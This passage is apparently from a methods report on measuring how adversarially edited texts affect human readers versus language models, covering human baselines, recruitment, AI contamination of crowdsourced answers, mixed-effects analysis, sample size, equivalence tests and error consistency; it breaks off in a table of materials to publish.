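The unlimited group should provide the main human result. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people see the question first and view the picture at their own pace, because this setup best matches how models are tested and produced the most agreement among people's answers. But it doesn't guarantee people's best performance. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large pictures, the published human accuracy is 98.95%. In Kang and colleagues' study, people scored only 60.6% with unlimited time, probably in part because they couldn't zoom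 in. Readers of texts should therefore be able to enlarge the type and look back at the passage.

### How long readers take

An edit can slow readers down without changing their answers. In Elsayed and colleagues' study, people took longer on average to respond to the altered pictures than to the originals or the controls in all three categories, although only two of the comparisons were statistically significant. A study of texts should record the response time for each item and use medians, so that a reader who takes a break doesn't distort the result.

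Attack substitutions can be compared directly with random ones, since both versions have about the same number of words. An added sentence takes time to read even if it has no other effect, so the right comparison is with the plainly irrelevant sentence described earlier:

extra time = median time with the relevant-looking sentence − median time with the plainly irrelevant one

If the median answer time is 24 seconds with the relevant-looking sentence and 21 seconds with the other one, and accuracy is equal, the relevant-looking sentence slowed readers by three seconds but misled them no more than the other did. Such an edit might still cause errors when time is short. These times should come from the group without a time limit, because a limit cuts off the slowest answers.

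### Competence and performance

A wrong answer may show that someone lacks an ability, or only that something prevented them from using it. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, takes this distinction from linguistics and developmental psychology. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability, and performance is what a person or machine does on a particular occasion. For example, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they know that things fall, but they still drop their toys because their hands are clumsy.

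Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer:

- Give the machine human limits. Elsayed and colleagues did this by blurring the networks' input roughly as the eye does.
- Give people the machine's limits. Zhou and Firestone did this by restricting people to a fixed set of labels.
- Adapt the task to each side when an identical task would be unfair. In one study, people's accuracy collapsed when pictures were cropped below a certain size, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. But the researchers had chosen the crops to suit people. With crops chosen to suit a network, its accuracy collapsed in the same way.

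Some differences remain after such adjustments, and Firestone gives the example of judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network tested was still not significantly above chance after a million. Those networks are old, but a difference that remains in a fair test is much better evidence that a model lacks an ability than one found in an unfair test.

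Mismatched instructions can make people and models seem to differ when they don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that people sometimes get instructions, practice trials and attention checks while models get only the bare question. It also notes that a model that can't answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones. Instructions strongly affected people's answers in Webson and colleagues' study, so if one side gets clearer instructions, the difference in scores may have little to do with ability.

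People can also use the distinction to excuse errors that matter. If a company runs a model without step-by-step reasoning, the model's errors affect customers even if it could have avoided them with reasoning turned on. A study should report the model's results both in its usual setting and in the one where it performs best.

### The model's side

The model should receive the same instruction, demonstrations and answer options as the readers. If readers practise on items with feedback, the prompt should include those items and their answers. Each test item should start a new conversation, so that the model never sees two versions of the same text together. Because readers see other items before each one, giving the model a whole list in a single conversation is a useful extra check.

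One run per item is not enough, because a model's answer may change when the prompt is repeated. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell notes that benchmark studies almost never check how often a model gives the same answer. Ten runs per item would show this, and the share of correct runs could serve as the model's score for that item. Ten runs of one model are still not equivalent to ten readers, because the runs all share that model's weaknesses.

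A study should test each model with reasoning both on and off if the model allows it. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested both settings on sentences that people find hard to understand. Stronger models outperformed people on some sentence structures, so a large difference between people and models does not always mean the models did worse.

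No evidence shows that turning off a model's reasoning is equivalent to hurrying a human reader. Asking a model to imitate a hurried person doesn't work well. Kang and colleagues asked 12 models to predict what a person would answer under each viewing condition, including after a glimpse of 80 milliseconds. The prompts changed between 9% and 60% of the models' answers, but each model's accuracy varied by at most 3 points across conditions, compared with 14 for people. The prompts also didn't bring the models' answers any closer to what people had actually answered.

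Scoring should not penalise a model for the format of its answer. "The claim is correct" should count as "true", even if the instruction asked for one word. In Kang and colleagues' study, some models answered certain prompts with full sentences instead of a single letter, so the researchers excluded those prompts for those models. This was fair to the models, but they did not all get the same prompts. Extracting the answer from the sentence would have avoided the problem. The researchers also limited answers from the models they ran themselves to eight tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves no room for written reasoning. A study that tests reasoning needs a much higher limit. Answers that remain unclear should count as wrong for both people and models, and the study should report their number separately.

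The study should test the target model alongside several current models that were not used to choose the edits, because the other models allow a fairer comparison with human readers.

### What to report

Wei and colleagues recommend ways to design, carry out and report human baselines, the human results that a model is compared with. They drew on research into measurement and AI evaluation, and turned the recommendations into a checklist. When they applied it to 115 published baselines, they found the lack of rigour and documentation described earlier, which is a serious problem for claims that a model is "super-human". Researchers can also use the checklist when planning a study.

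Kang and colleagues also audited 101 reports that introduced benchmarks of questions about pictures, drawn from a January 2026 version of a collection. Only 49 included a human baseline, and 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one report stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the studies may still have been carefully run. But without those details, readers can't tell whether a human score came from a quick look or from careful study.

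*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, covers what to disclose about a human baseline, including the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's. A study of edited texts should also publish its lists, the exact instructions and prompts, the order of the questions, any time limit, the number of runs and the scoring rule.

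## Finding readers and keeping AI out of their answers

Even a fair task gives a misleading result if the wrong people do it, or if they have a chatbot do it. Researchers should therefore decide whose errors they want to measure before recruiting anyone, and then make sure those people do the task themselves.

### Whose errors the study should measure

A study of whether an edited review or news item would mislead the public needs typical readers, including some who read poorly. Fluent readers are better for finding out what careful reading can achieve. An organisation whose moderators check a model's decisions should test moderators, who expect tampering and have practice at spotting it.

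Researchers often recruit whoever is easiest to reach. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to evaluating systems that people use, looked at 13 language-processing papers with user evaluations. Only three recruited domain experts. The others used crowdworkers or students, or didn't describe their participants. The guide suggests working with an organisation that is already in contact with suitable participants, as one team did when it recruited through a mental health support platform to test a training system for counsellors.

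There is little evidence on whether language skill changes the effect of an edit. It probably does, since a reader who doesn't know the word "fissures" can't tell that the edited bridge passage still describes damage. The closest evidence comes from the research on probability problems described earlier, where unnecessary description did the most harm to people who were less confident with numbers. There is also little evidence on expertise. Raman and colleagues' graduate students in machine learning scored 11 points lower on edited passages, but the study had no other readers to compare them with, so it doesn't show whether their training helped.

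A study could start to fill this gap by giving every reader a short vocabulary test and reporting results separately for stronger and weaker readers, including each group's accuracy on the unedited texts.

According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, outsiders can't interpret a comparison with "experts" unless they know what kind of experts they were. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a template for documenting human evaluations, includes questions about how researchers recruited people, whom they excluded, what practice they gave participants and how many belonged to each subgroup.

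### Pay, consent and offensive texts

Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker on Amazon's platform, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that a handful of institutions followed fair-pay guidelines but the work was typically underpaid. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Justin Sulik argues that low pay also harms the data, because poorly paid people rush through long, boring surveys.

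Researchers should set pay by the hour, using task times from a pilot. Experts cost far more than crowdworkers. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI models on biology tasks, paid qualified biologists $200 per task with a five-hour limit, which comes to at least $40 an hour.

Webson and colleagues paid bonuses for correct answers in 2023, but such bonuses are riskier now because they give readers a reason to consult a chatbot. A flat rate avoids that incentive.

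A neutral instruction doesn't tell readers that some texts contain edits. The consent form can truthfully say that the study is about how people read short texts, that a full explanation will follow and that the software records certain behaviour. The debriefing should then explain the edits, correct any false statements readers may have believed and let them withdraw their answers. An ethics board should approve this plan in advance.

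Some of the source texts may be offensive, since content filters are a common target of attacks. A study should leave out abusive texts unless it needs them. If it does, it should warn people before they agree to take part, and let them skip any text or stop without losing pay. Replacing slurs with milder words isn't a good solution, because that edit may itself change the correct answer. The study should also report how often readers skipped each version. If an edit disguises a slur, fewer people may skip the edited text, in which case the readers of the two versions would no longer be comparable.

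### Why answers from a chatbot do so much harm

A reader who gives the bridge passage to a chatbot and copies its answer adds a measurement of a model to the human results. Comparing people with models is the whole purpose of the study, so even a few such answers can distort its main finding. If c is the share of answers that come from AI, and it is the same for original and edited versions, then

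observed drop = (1 − c) × human drop + c × model drop

Suppose c is 10%, people's accuracy drops by 2 points, and the model's drops by 60. The measured drop would be 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 60 = 7.8 points, nearly four times the true human drop, and 6 of those points would come from the model.

If the chatbot is robust, the bias is towards zero instead. With a human drop of 10 points and a chatbot drop of 0, the measured human drop will be 9 points. Either way, people and the chatbot look more alike than they are, because the observed difference between them is (1 − c) times the real one.

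The model drop in the formula is that of the chatbot readers consulted, which is rarely the target model. Edits tuned to an old classifier may barely affect a current chatbot, in which case AI answers would hide the errors people make on their own. Researchers can estimate this drop by giving the same items to the most popular chatbots.

Readers may also ask a chatbot for help mainly when a text looks odd. Suppose people answer 90% of originals and 80% of edited texts correctly, and the chatbot scores 95% on both. If readers use it for none of the originals but 20% of the edited texts, accuracy on the edited texts will be 83%, and the measured drop will be 7 points instead of 10.

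Researchers can also use the formula in reverse to see how much contamination would explain their result:

human drop = (observed drop − c × model drop) / (1 − c)

If the observed drop is 5 points and the model drop is 60, the estimated human drop is 2.1 points when c is 5%, and zero when c is just over 8%. A study with these results can't show that the edits misled anyone unless it can rule out contamination of 8%.

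### How common AI answers are

In 2025, Sean Westwood, a professor of government at Dartmouth College, published a study in the journal PNAS of an AI agent he built to complete surveys on its own. In the abstract, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), he argues that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a person.

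The study showed what an agent can do, but not how many agents take part in real studies. Sulik made this objection to the Association for Psychological Science, as did Leib Litman, a cofounder of the recruitment company CloudResearch. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) add that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks its members over time. They also object that Westwood withheld the code. PNAS rejected their reply. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, a recruitment platform with a commercial interest in the question, and another used to advise the company.

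Prolific also compared ten platforms in a 2026 study of 5,200 respondents, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. The researchers detected agents in 11% to 16% of responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk and in 1% or less on every other platform. The detected responses looked more like the work of scripted bots than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human respondents had an effect several times larger than that of AI.

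Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific paid for the study, built the detection tool and employs two of the authors. Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate, and says outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't given them access to the tool. In a test, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. That is encouraging, but only five AI systems produced the AI surveys, and others may be harder to catch.

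The Mechanical Turk figure is now mostly of historical interest because the platform closed permanently on September 30, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). Whoever ran the bots there may have moved elsewhere.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, university researchers Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found higher rates. They gave a survey with AI-detection tests to 893 respondents on seven online platforms and to 211 people in person. Anyone who failed at least one of the five most effective tests counted as failing. The failure rate was 2.4% in person, 6% on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five other platforms and 41% on a service that used Mechanical Turk. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. Online respondents can also fail by looking up answers or pasting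 text, so not every failure is necessarily an AI agent.

Even a low rate of AI answers can inflate the human drop measured in a study of edited texts. If the gap between 6% and 2.4% did reflect AI answers, their share, c, would be about 4%. With a model drop of 60 points, a true human drop of 2 points would then be measured as 4.3 points.

The dispute is mainly about autonomous agents, but the formula applies equally to people who ask a chatbot for help, who seem to be more common. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* analysed keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted answers apparently written by AI or another outside source, despite the researchers' efforts to discourage it. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review in the journal Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological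 Science, puts reported use of language models at close to one third in text-heavy crowd work. It describes such tasks as the most vulnerable and supervised or identity-checked studies as less vulnerable.

These estimates come largely from tasks with written answers. Readers who only have to click "true" or "false" may have less reason to use a chatbot, since reading a short passage is often quicker than copying it into one. But researchers should check this, especially if the passages are long.

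### What each safeguard costs and misses

| Safeguard | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised sessions | Staff time, usually for fewer and less varied readers | Very little, if the supervisor can see the reader's devices |
| Platform checks | Often a higher price per reader | People who take part themselves but ask a chatbot for help |
| Behavioural records | Programming, analysis and some loss of privacy | Help from a second device |
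| Small in-person sample | Some supervised sessions | Small differences, and which online readers used AI |

Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026), in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, rate live supervised sessions as the most reliable safeguard, but also as very demanding for staff. Sessions can take place by video, with readers answering aloud. Asking people not to use AI requires almost no resources and helps somewhat, but Rilla and colleagues cite a study in which up to 24% of crowdworkers used it anyway. Reminders can also make people suspicious, which is a particular problem in a study that later asks whether the texts looked altered.

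Platforms that check identities and manage their own members may be worth the higher price. In *The AI agent debate in online research*, Bradley (2026) puts the cost of a respondent who meets a strict quality standard at $8.26 on such platforms and $74.43 on marketplaces that resell access to other panels. Bradley is chief executive of Prolific, which is one of the platforms that check identities and manage their own members, so these figures need independent confirmation. According to the 2026 review, nobody has independently tested platforms' defences against determined attackers.

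Behavioural records include typing, pasting and switching to another window. They work best when readers type, but a true-or-false task involves very little typing. The final open question, which asks about anything odd, provides one typing sample but can't show whether a reader had help on earlier items.

Response times can also help detect AI, but only in combination with other evidence. In *Of Bots and Men*, Link, Özüdoğru and colleagues had an AI agent complete a word-by-word reading experiment. The agent's average times and accuracy resembled people's, but a classifier that combined several measures could distinguish it from people. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, researchers had suspected bots in their Prolific data because of unusual response times, but they concede that those patterns were not sufficient evidence.

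An in-person sample is the most useful addition to an online study. These readers should answer the same lists of items under supervision. If their accuracy drops by 2 points, the online readers' by 7.8 and the chatbot's by 60, the implied contamination is

c = (online drop − in-person drop) / (model drop − in-person drop) = 5.8 / 58 = 10%

This is only a rough estimate, because the two groups may also differ in age or fluency, and small samples vary by chance. It is useless when the chatbot's drop is close to people's, but in that case contamination hardly biases the result. Researchers can also use the in-person group to find detection tests that wrongly flag honest people. Zhang and colleagues discarded several tests because more than 16% of their in-person participants failed them.

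Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting broadly for a first study and inviting only the "high quality" participants to the main one. Here, high accuracy should not count as high quality. In the keystroke study, participants who outsourced their answers outperformed the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations, so choosing the best performers could fill the main study with chatbot users.

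### Deciding in advance whom to exclude

Researchers should publish their exclusion rules, with exact thresholds, before collecting any answers. For example, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* excluded everyone who scored below 0.7 on an automated bot check that runs from 0 to 1, or who failed a separate detection question. Such checks can flag different people. In a case described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), an earlier version of Rilla and colleagues' paper, only 2 of the 16 people who failed a detection question also had low scores on the bot check.

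Researchers can reasonably exclude readers who don't finish the session, finish impossibly fast, admit to using AI, or get several easy, unedited filler items wrong. One failed attention check is weak evidence of carelessness, because careful people have lapses too. Readers will be more honest about AI use if they know that admitting it won't affect their pay.

A study should never exclude readers for low accuracy on edited items. Suppose all 100 readers score 90% on the originals, and on the edited texts 80 of them still score 90% while the other 20 score 50%. The average on the edited texts is 82%, a drop of 8 points. A rule that excludes anyone below 60% on those texts would remove the 20 readers whom the edits fooled, and the drop would disappear. Nor should a study exclude readers for low accuracy on items whose correct answer changed.

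Filtering readers on the original versions of test items exaggerates the drop in accuracy, because it removes people who were merely unlucky on those items and so raises accuracy on the originals. Filtering on filler items avoids this because they don't count towards either score.

Researchers also should not exclude people because their answers match a chatbot's. On true-or-false items, an edit may mislead a reader and a model into the same wrong answer, which is what the study is meant to detect. *ABC-Bench* compared its biologists' submissions with AI responses to check for cheating, but those submissions were long written work, where such a check makes sense.

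Researchers should apply the exclusion rules before they look at accuracy on the test items. They should report how many participants they excluded from each group, and give the results with and without them. If the drop in human accuracy changes substantially, the conclusion depends on who counts as a genuine reader.

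## How many texts and readers are needed, and how to analyse the answers

The numbers of items and readers matter separately from the total number of answers. If a study collected 1,200 answers from different readers of one edited text, it would show how people handle that text but little about how they handle others. If all 1,200 answers came from one reader, the results would reveal little about anyone else.

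### Why the answers are not independent

The formula applied earlier to the study of 100 texts treats every answer as independent. But a strong reader gets most items right, and most readers get a hard item wrong, so answers that share a reader or an item are correlated. Answers about the same edited item are also linked because the same kind of edit may ruin one item and leave another unharmed. Ten readers stumbling over one clumsy substitution is therefore weaker evidence about substitutions in general than ten readers stumbling over ten different ones.

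Experimenters usually allow for differences between people but often forget differences between texts. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008), in *Mixed-effects modeling with crossed random effects for subjects and items*, credit a 1973 paper by Clark with making language researchers aware of the problem. They argue that nobody could list all possible sentences, so the texts in an experiment are a sample, just as the participants are. Clark's solution combined two analyses, one of each participant's average and one of each item's average. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, either analysis used alone produced false positives at least ten times as often as it should.

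### A model that allows for readers and items

Researchers can now put both kinds of variation into one analysis, called a mixed model. For right-or-wrong answers it predicts the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of being correct. Let E be 1 for an edited version and 0 for an original, and let M be 1 for an answer from the language model and 0 for one from a person. Then

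log-odds = β₀ + β₁E + β₂M + β₃EM + (u₀ + u₁E) + (w₀ + w₁E + w₂M + w₃EM)

The β terms are averages. β₁ is the edit's effect on people's log-odds, and β₃, the interaction, is its effect on the language model's log-odds minus its effect on people's. In the earlier example, where people fall from 90% to 80% and the model from 90% to 30%, β₁ is −0.81 and β₃ is −2.23, ignoring differences between readers and items.

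Each reader has their own u₀ and u₁, because some people read better than others and some are easier to mislead. These two terms don't apply to the language model. Each item has its own w terms, because some items are harder and some edits do more damage, and both of these effects may differ between people and the model. The analysis estimates how widely these terms vary and uses that to work out how uncertain the averages are.

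Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, recommend including every source of variation that the design can estimate. If the software can't fit the full model, they suggest dropping complicated interactions that probably don't exist. Here w₃ should stay, because items surely differ in how much more they mislead the model than people, and leaving it out would make the estimate of β₃ look more precise than it is. It would be better to remove the correlations between terms first. In their small worked example, Baayen and colleagues removed one such correlation because the software estimated it at exactly −1, a sign that the model was too complicated for the data.

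A language model that gives the same answer on every run can also cause problems, because an item answered correctly ten times out of ten has infinite log-odds. Bootstrapping the accuracy drops avoids this. The researcher randomly draws items from the study, allowing repeats, does the same with readers, and recalculates the drops. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval.

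### When percentage points and log-odds disagree

The interaction can change direction with the scale, as these invented results show:

| | Original | Edited | Accuracy drop | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 90% | 5 points | −0.75 |
| Model | 60% | 50% | 10 points | −0.41 |

The model's error rate rose from 40% to 50%, and people's rose from 5% to 10%. The model lost twice as much accuracy in percentage points, but people lost more in log-odds because their error rate doubled. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, a study of true-or-false judgments, explains that two influences can add up on one scale but interact on another.

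The better scale depends on the study's question. Percentage points suit an organisation that wants to know how many extra mistakes to expect. Log-odds give more weight to changes near 0% and 100%, which may be better for judging how strongly an edit affects people who rarely make mistakes. A study should name its main scale in advance and report results on both. If people and the model start from the same accuracy, both scales give the same answer about which lost more, so it helps to choose items on which the two are about equally accurate before the edits.

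The β terms describe a typical reader and item, so converting them directly into percentages doesn't give the average drop. To get it, the researcher should use the fitted model to predict the probability of a correct answer for each reader and item in both versions, then average the differences between the versions.

### Why more texts can help more than more readers

For the rotating lists described earlier, the variance of the measured human drop D is roughly

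var(D) = a/I + b/P + 2s/n

where I is the number of items, P the number of readers and n the number of answers per version. The other three letters are variances. a measures how much the true drop differs between items, b how much it differs between readers, and s how much single answers vary for other reasons. The formula follows from the standard error that Judd and colleagues give for counterbalanced designs.

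Suppose a is 0.04, b is 0.0025 and s is 0.1. The drop then has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between items and 5 between readers. An edit that lowers accuracy by 90 points on one item in twenty, and does nothing to the rest, would produce about that much variation between items. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance:

| Items | Readers | Answers per version | Share of variance due to items | 95% margin |
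|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 120 | 1,200 | 64% | 4.5 points |
| 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 | 95% | 3.7 points |
| 480 | 120 | 1,200 | 31% | 3.2 points |

Using four times as many items, without collecting more answers, narrows the margin more than using ten times as many readers and answers. With 120 items, no number of readers could bring the margin below 3.6 points. Judd and colleagues cite a review of research on judging deception in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets to judge. With 12 items and the variances assumed here, adding readers could not bring the margin below about 11 points.

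An analysis that ignored differences between items would put the margin in the top row at 2.7 points. If the edits had no effect on average, about 24% of studies analysed this way would still find a significant change, instead of 5%. With 1,200 readers, about 65% would, because adding readers narrows the margin without making the items more representative. The smaller margin is justified only if the conclusion is limited to those 120 texts.

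No reader has to read all 480 items, because separate groups can read separate sets, as in designs that Judd and colleagues describe. With four versions and 40 items per reader, each reader still gives ten answers per version, and each version of an item gets two or three answers on average. The extra work is in preparing the items. If 42% of candidates pass the panel, as on RTE, 120 items require about 290 candidates and 480 require about 1,140.

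Researchers need a pilot to estimate the three variances. They can't estimate *a* from the published answers to edited reviews, because there is only about one sentiment answer for every two texts. A pilot needs fewer items, each with many readers. Its estimates will be uncertain, so the final margin may be wider than planned. A blog post on this kind of design, *planning for precision* (2017), suggests planning for an 80% chance that the margin will be no wider than the target. In its example, this adds about 9% to the expected margin.

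Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend using simulation rather than relying on a formula alone. They drew small samples from a word recognition experiment in which 1,020 people responded to 420 words. The full data showed a 16-millisecond effect, but samples of 40 people and 40 words detected it only 41% of the time. They advise at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people responding to 40 words in each condition. This rule is for reaction times, so a study of edited texts should simulate its own design.

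Their data also show a problem with standardised effect sizes. When they averaged each person's responses before calculating the effect size, it was 0.19 with 20 words and 0.87 with all 420, although the effect in milliseconds was the same. Averaging over more words removes noise, which increases the standardised effect size. This is another reason to compare studies of edited texts in percentage points.

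### The comparison with a model needs more texts still

The 4.5-point margin applies only to the human drop. The difference between the human drop and the model's is less certain, because a model that answers consistently tends to get an item either completely right or completely wrong. Suppose the edits turn 30% of the model's answers from right to wrong and leave the rest unchanged. The model's drop then has a between-item variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the model's failures are unrelated to people's, the difference between the two drops has a between-item variance of 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. The margin for that difference is 9.3 points with 120 items and 120 readers, and 5.2 points with 480 items.

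Running the model more times reduces only the uncertainty caused by variation in its answers to the same text. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark that compares people's reasoning with that of language models, estimated three sources of uncertainty separately. The choice of 37 questions and the choice of five people contributed about equally, and variation between runs contributed less. The best estimate placed GPT-5 at the 98th percentile of human performance, but the 95% lower confidence bound was the 86th percentile.

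### Showing that people are not affected

A drop that isn't statistically significant may mean that there is no real drop, or that the study was too small to detect one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", almost all on the basis of a non-significant result.

A study cannot show that a drop is exactly zero, but it can show that the drop is too small to matter. The researcher first sets the smallest drop that would matter, say 5 points, and then uses an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a change of 5 points or more in either direction. They do if the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between −5 and 5. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% risk of error.

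The table shows both this test and the usual one applied to invented results. The top three rows have 120 items and 120 readers. The last row has 1,000 items, 1,000 readers and 10,000 answers per version.

| Measured drop | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −3.5 to 5.5 | −2.8 to 4.8 | Too small to matter |
| 3 points | −1.5 to 7.5 | −0.8 to 6.8 | Undecided |
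| 8 points | 3.5 to 12.5 | 4.2 to 11.8 | Real, but possibly too small to matter |
| 2 points | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.7 to 3.3 | Real, but too small to matter |

Neither the 1-point nor the 3-point drop would be significant in the usual test, but only the 1-point result supports the claim that people are not affected. Isager and Fitzgerald extend the procedure by also testing whether an effect is clearly larger than the limit. The 8-point drop would fail this test because its interval extends below 5.

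If the only claim is that the edits don't lower accuracy by 5 points, a single test against the upper limit is enough, as Lakens notes. Even with that test, the study with 120 items would often fail to support the claim. It would rule out a 5-point drop 71% of the time if the true drop were zero, and only 37% of the time if the true drop were 2 points. With 480 items and the same number of readers and answers, those chances rise to 92% and 57%.

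The limit should depend on how people will use the result. A moderation team that can tolerate two extra mistakes per 100 texts needs a limit of 2 points, and a much larger study. Lakens suggests that researchers without a theoretical or practical reason for a limit use the smallest effect they have enough participants to detect. That is a poor choice here, because researchers with a smaller study could dismiss a larger drop as unimportant. Setting the limit after seeing the answers would be even worse.

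### Items that are too easy

An equivalence test of accuracy can make a harmful edit look harmless if readers get nearly every item right. Suppose an edit lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.7 on every item. Accuracy would fall from 80% to about 67% on harder items, but only from 99% to 98% on very easy ones, a drop that may be small enough to pass the test.

This is a ceiling effect. In *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor effect*, Šimkovic and Träuble (2019) used simulations to show that ceilings biased estimates of the difference between groups and led equivalence tests to wrong decisions. Sometimes the results became both more biased and more certain. They also describe a dispute that shows how hard it is to deal with a ceiling afterwards. A 2008 study found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words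 about cleanliness. When a replication found no difference, the original author blamed a ceiling, because many participants had given the highest possible rating. Other researchers reanalysed the data in several ways and mostly disagreed with her.

It is better to pilot the original items and aim for an average accuracy of about 75% to 90%. Passages that need careful reading can bring accuracy into this range, but ambiguous questions can't, because they have no settled answer. A study of easy, everyday texts should use them and limit its conclusion to them.

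Šimkovic and Träuble recommend models suited to bounded scores, and the mixed model above is one of these. But it doesn't account for guessing, which keeps expected accuracy on true-or-false items from falling below about 50%. Items with three or more answer options leave more room for accuracy to drop.

### Testing several kinds of edit

A study that tests word substitutions, label swaps and irrelevant context has three chances of a false positive. If none of these edits had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

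Holm's method keeps this at 5%. It compares the smallest of the three p-values with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, and stops at the first one above its threshold. With p-values of 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, only the smallest counts as significant, because the method stops at 0.030, which is above 0.025.

Equivalence tests need the same correction if the researcher will report whichever edits pass, but not if the claim is that all three kinds of edit are harmless, because all three tests must pass to support that claim.

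### Whether people and the model fail on the same items

Equal drops in accuracy don't show that people and a model share the same weaknesses. If each gets 20 of 100 edited items wrong, those could be the same 20 items or entirely different ones. For an organisation that has people check the model's answers, the overlap may matter more than either total.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure called error consistency. It is the same kappa used earlier for the two models that audited remarks, but applied to whether each answer is right or wrong. If the two accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

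chance agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

In the table, one reader and one model answer the same 100 edited items. They agree on an item when both are right or both are wrong. In every case the reader gets 80 right and the model 70, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62. When they mostly miss the same items, κ is (0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63.

| Errors | Both right | Only the reader wrong | Only the model wrong | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
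|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 56 | 14 | 24 | 6 | 62% | 0 |
| Mostly shared | 68 | 2 | 12 | 18 | 86% | 0.63 |
| Shared as far as possible | 70 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 90% | 0.74 |

The reader catches 24 of the model's 30 mistakes if their errors are unrelated, but only 10 if their errors overlap as much as possible, a difference that accuracy alone would not show.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks. The networks' errors agreed closely with one another, but on two of the three kinds of altered picture, they matched people's errors little more often than chance would predict. The study used pictures and networks from 2020 or earlier, so its result doesn't predict how current language models respond to edited texts.

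Kappa is harder to interpret when the accuracies differ. In the table it can't exceed 0.74, because the model makes ten more mistakes than the reader. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein and colleagues (2025) prove that kappa is always zero if one side makes no mistakes and the other makes some. A low kappa between people and a much weaker model may therefore reflect the gap in accuracy. Klein and colleagues also show that, when the accuracies are equal, kappa is the proportion of answers one side would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

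Kappa is also imprecise. In their simulations, its 95% interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 answers. They advise at least 1,000 answers from each side, with accuracy near 75% and no higher than 90%. When they reanalysed a comparison of 52 image models, people still agreed with each other more than with the models, but many differences between models could have been due to chance.

In the plan with 120 items, each reader answers only ten edited items of a given kind, far too few to estimate a separate kappa for each reader. The researcher can instead pair every reader's answer with the model's answer to the same text and pool the pairs. The resulting 1,200 pairs are not independent, because each of the model's answers appears in ten pairs, one for each reader, so the bootstrap should again resample whole items and readers.

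People and models may both fail on items that were hard before any editing, so some of their agreement has nothing to do with the edits. The study should also calculate kappa for the original versions. If kappa is 0.3 for the originals and 0.6 for the edited texts, and the accuracies are similar, the edits probably exploit a shared weakness. If it is 0.3 for both, there is no sign that the edits exploit one. When items have three or more options, the study can also check whether people and the model chose the same wrong answer, which kappa ignores if it is calculated only from whether each answer was right.

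### What to preregister and publish

Preregistration means publishing the plan, with a date, before collecting the answers. The plan should state:

- the main comparison, its scale and the largest drop that would not matter;
- the numbers of items, readers and model runs, and the variances assumed in choosing them;
- the rules for excluding readers and for dropping items the panel rejects;
- the mixed model, and which terms to remove if the software can't fit it;
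- the correction for testing several kinds of edit;
- the language models, with their settings and prompts.

Anything the researchers think of later can still go into the paper, as long as they label it as unplanned.

After the study, they should publish the raw material as well as the totals:

| Material | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of every item, including rejected ones | Check the edits and test new models |
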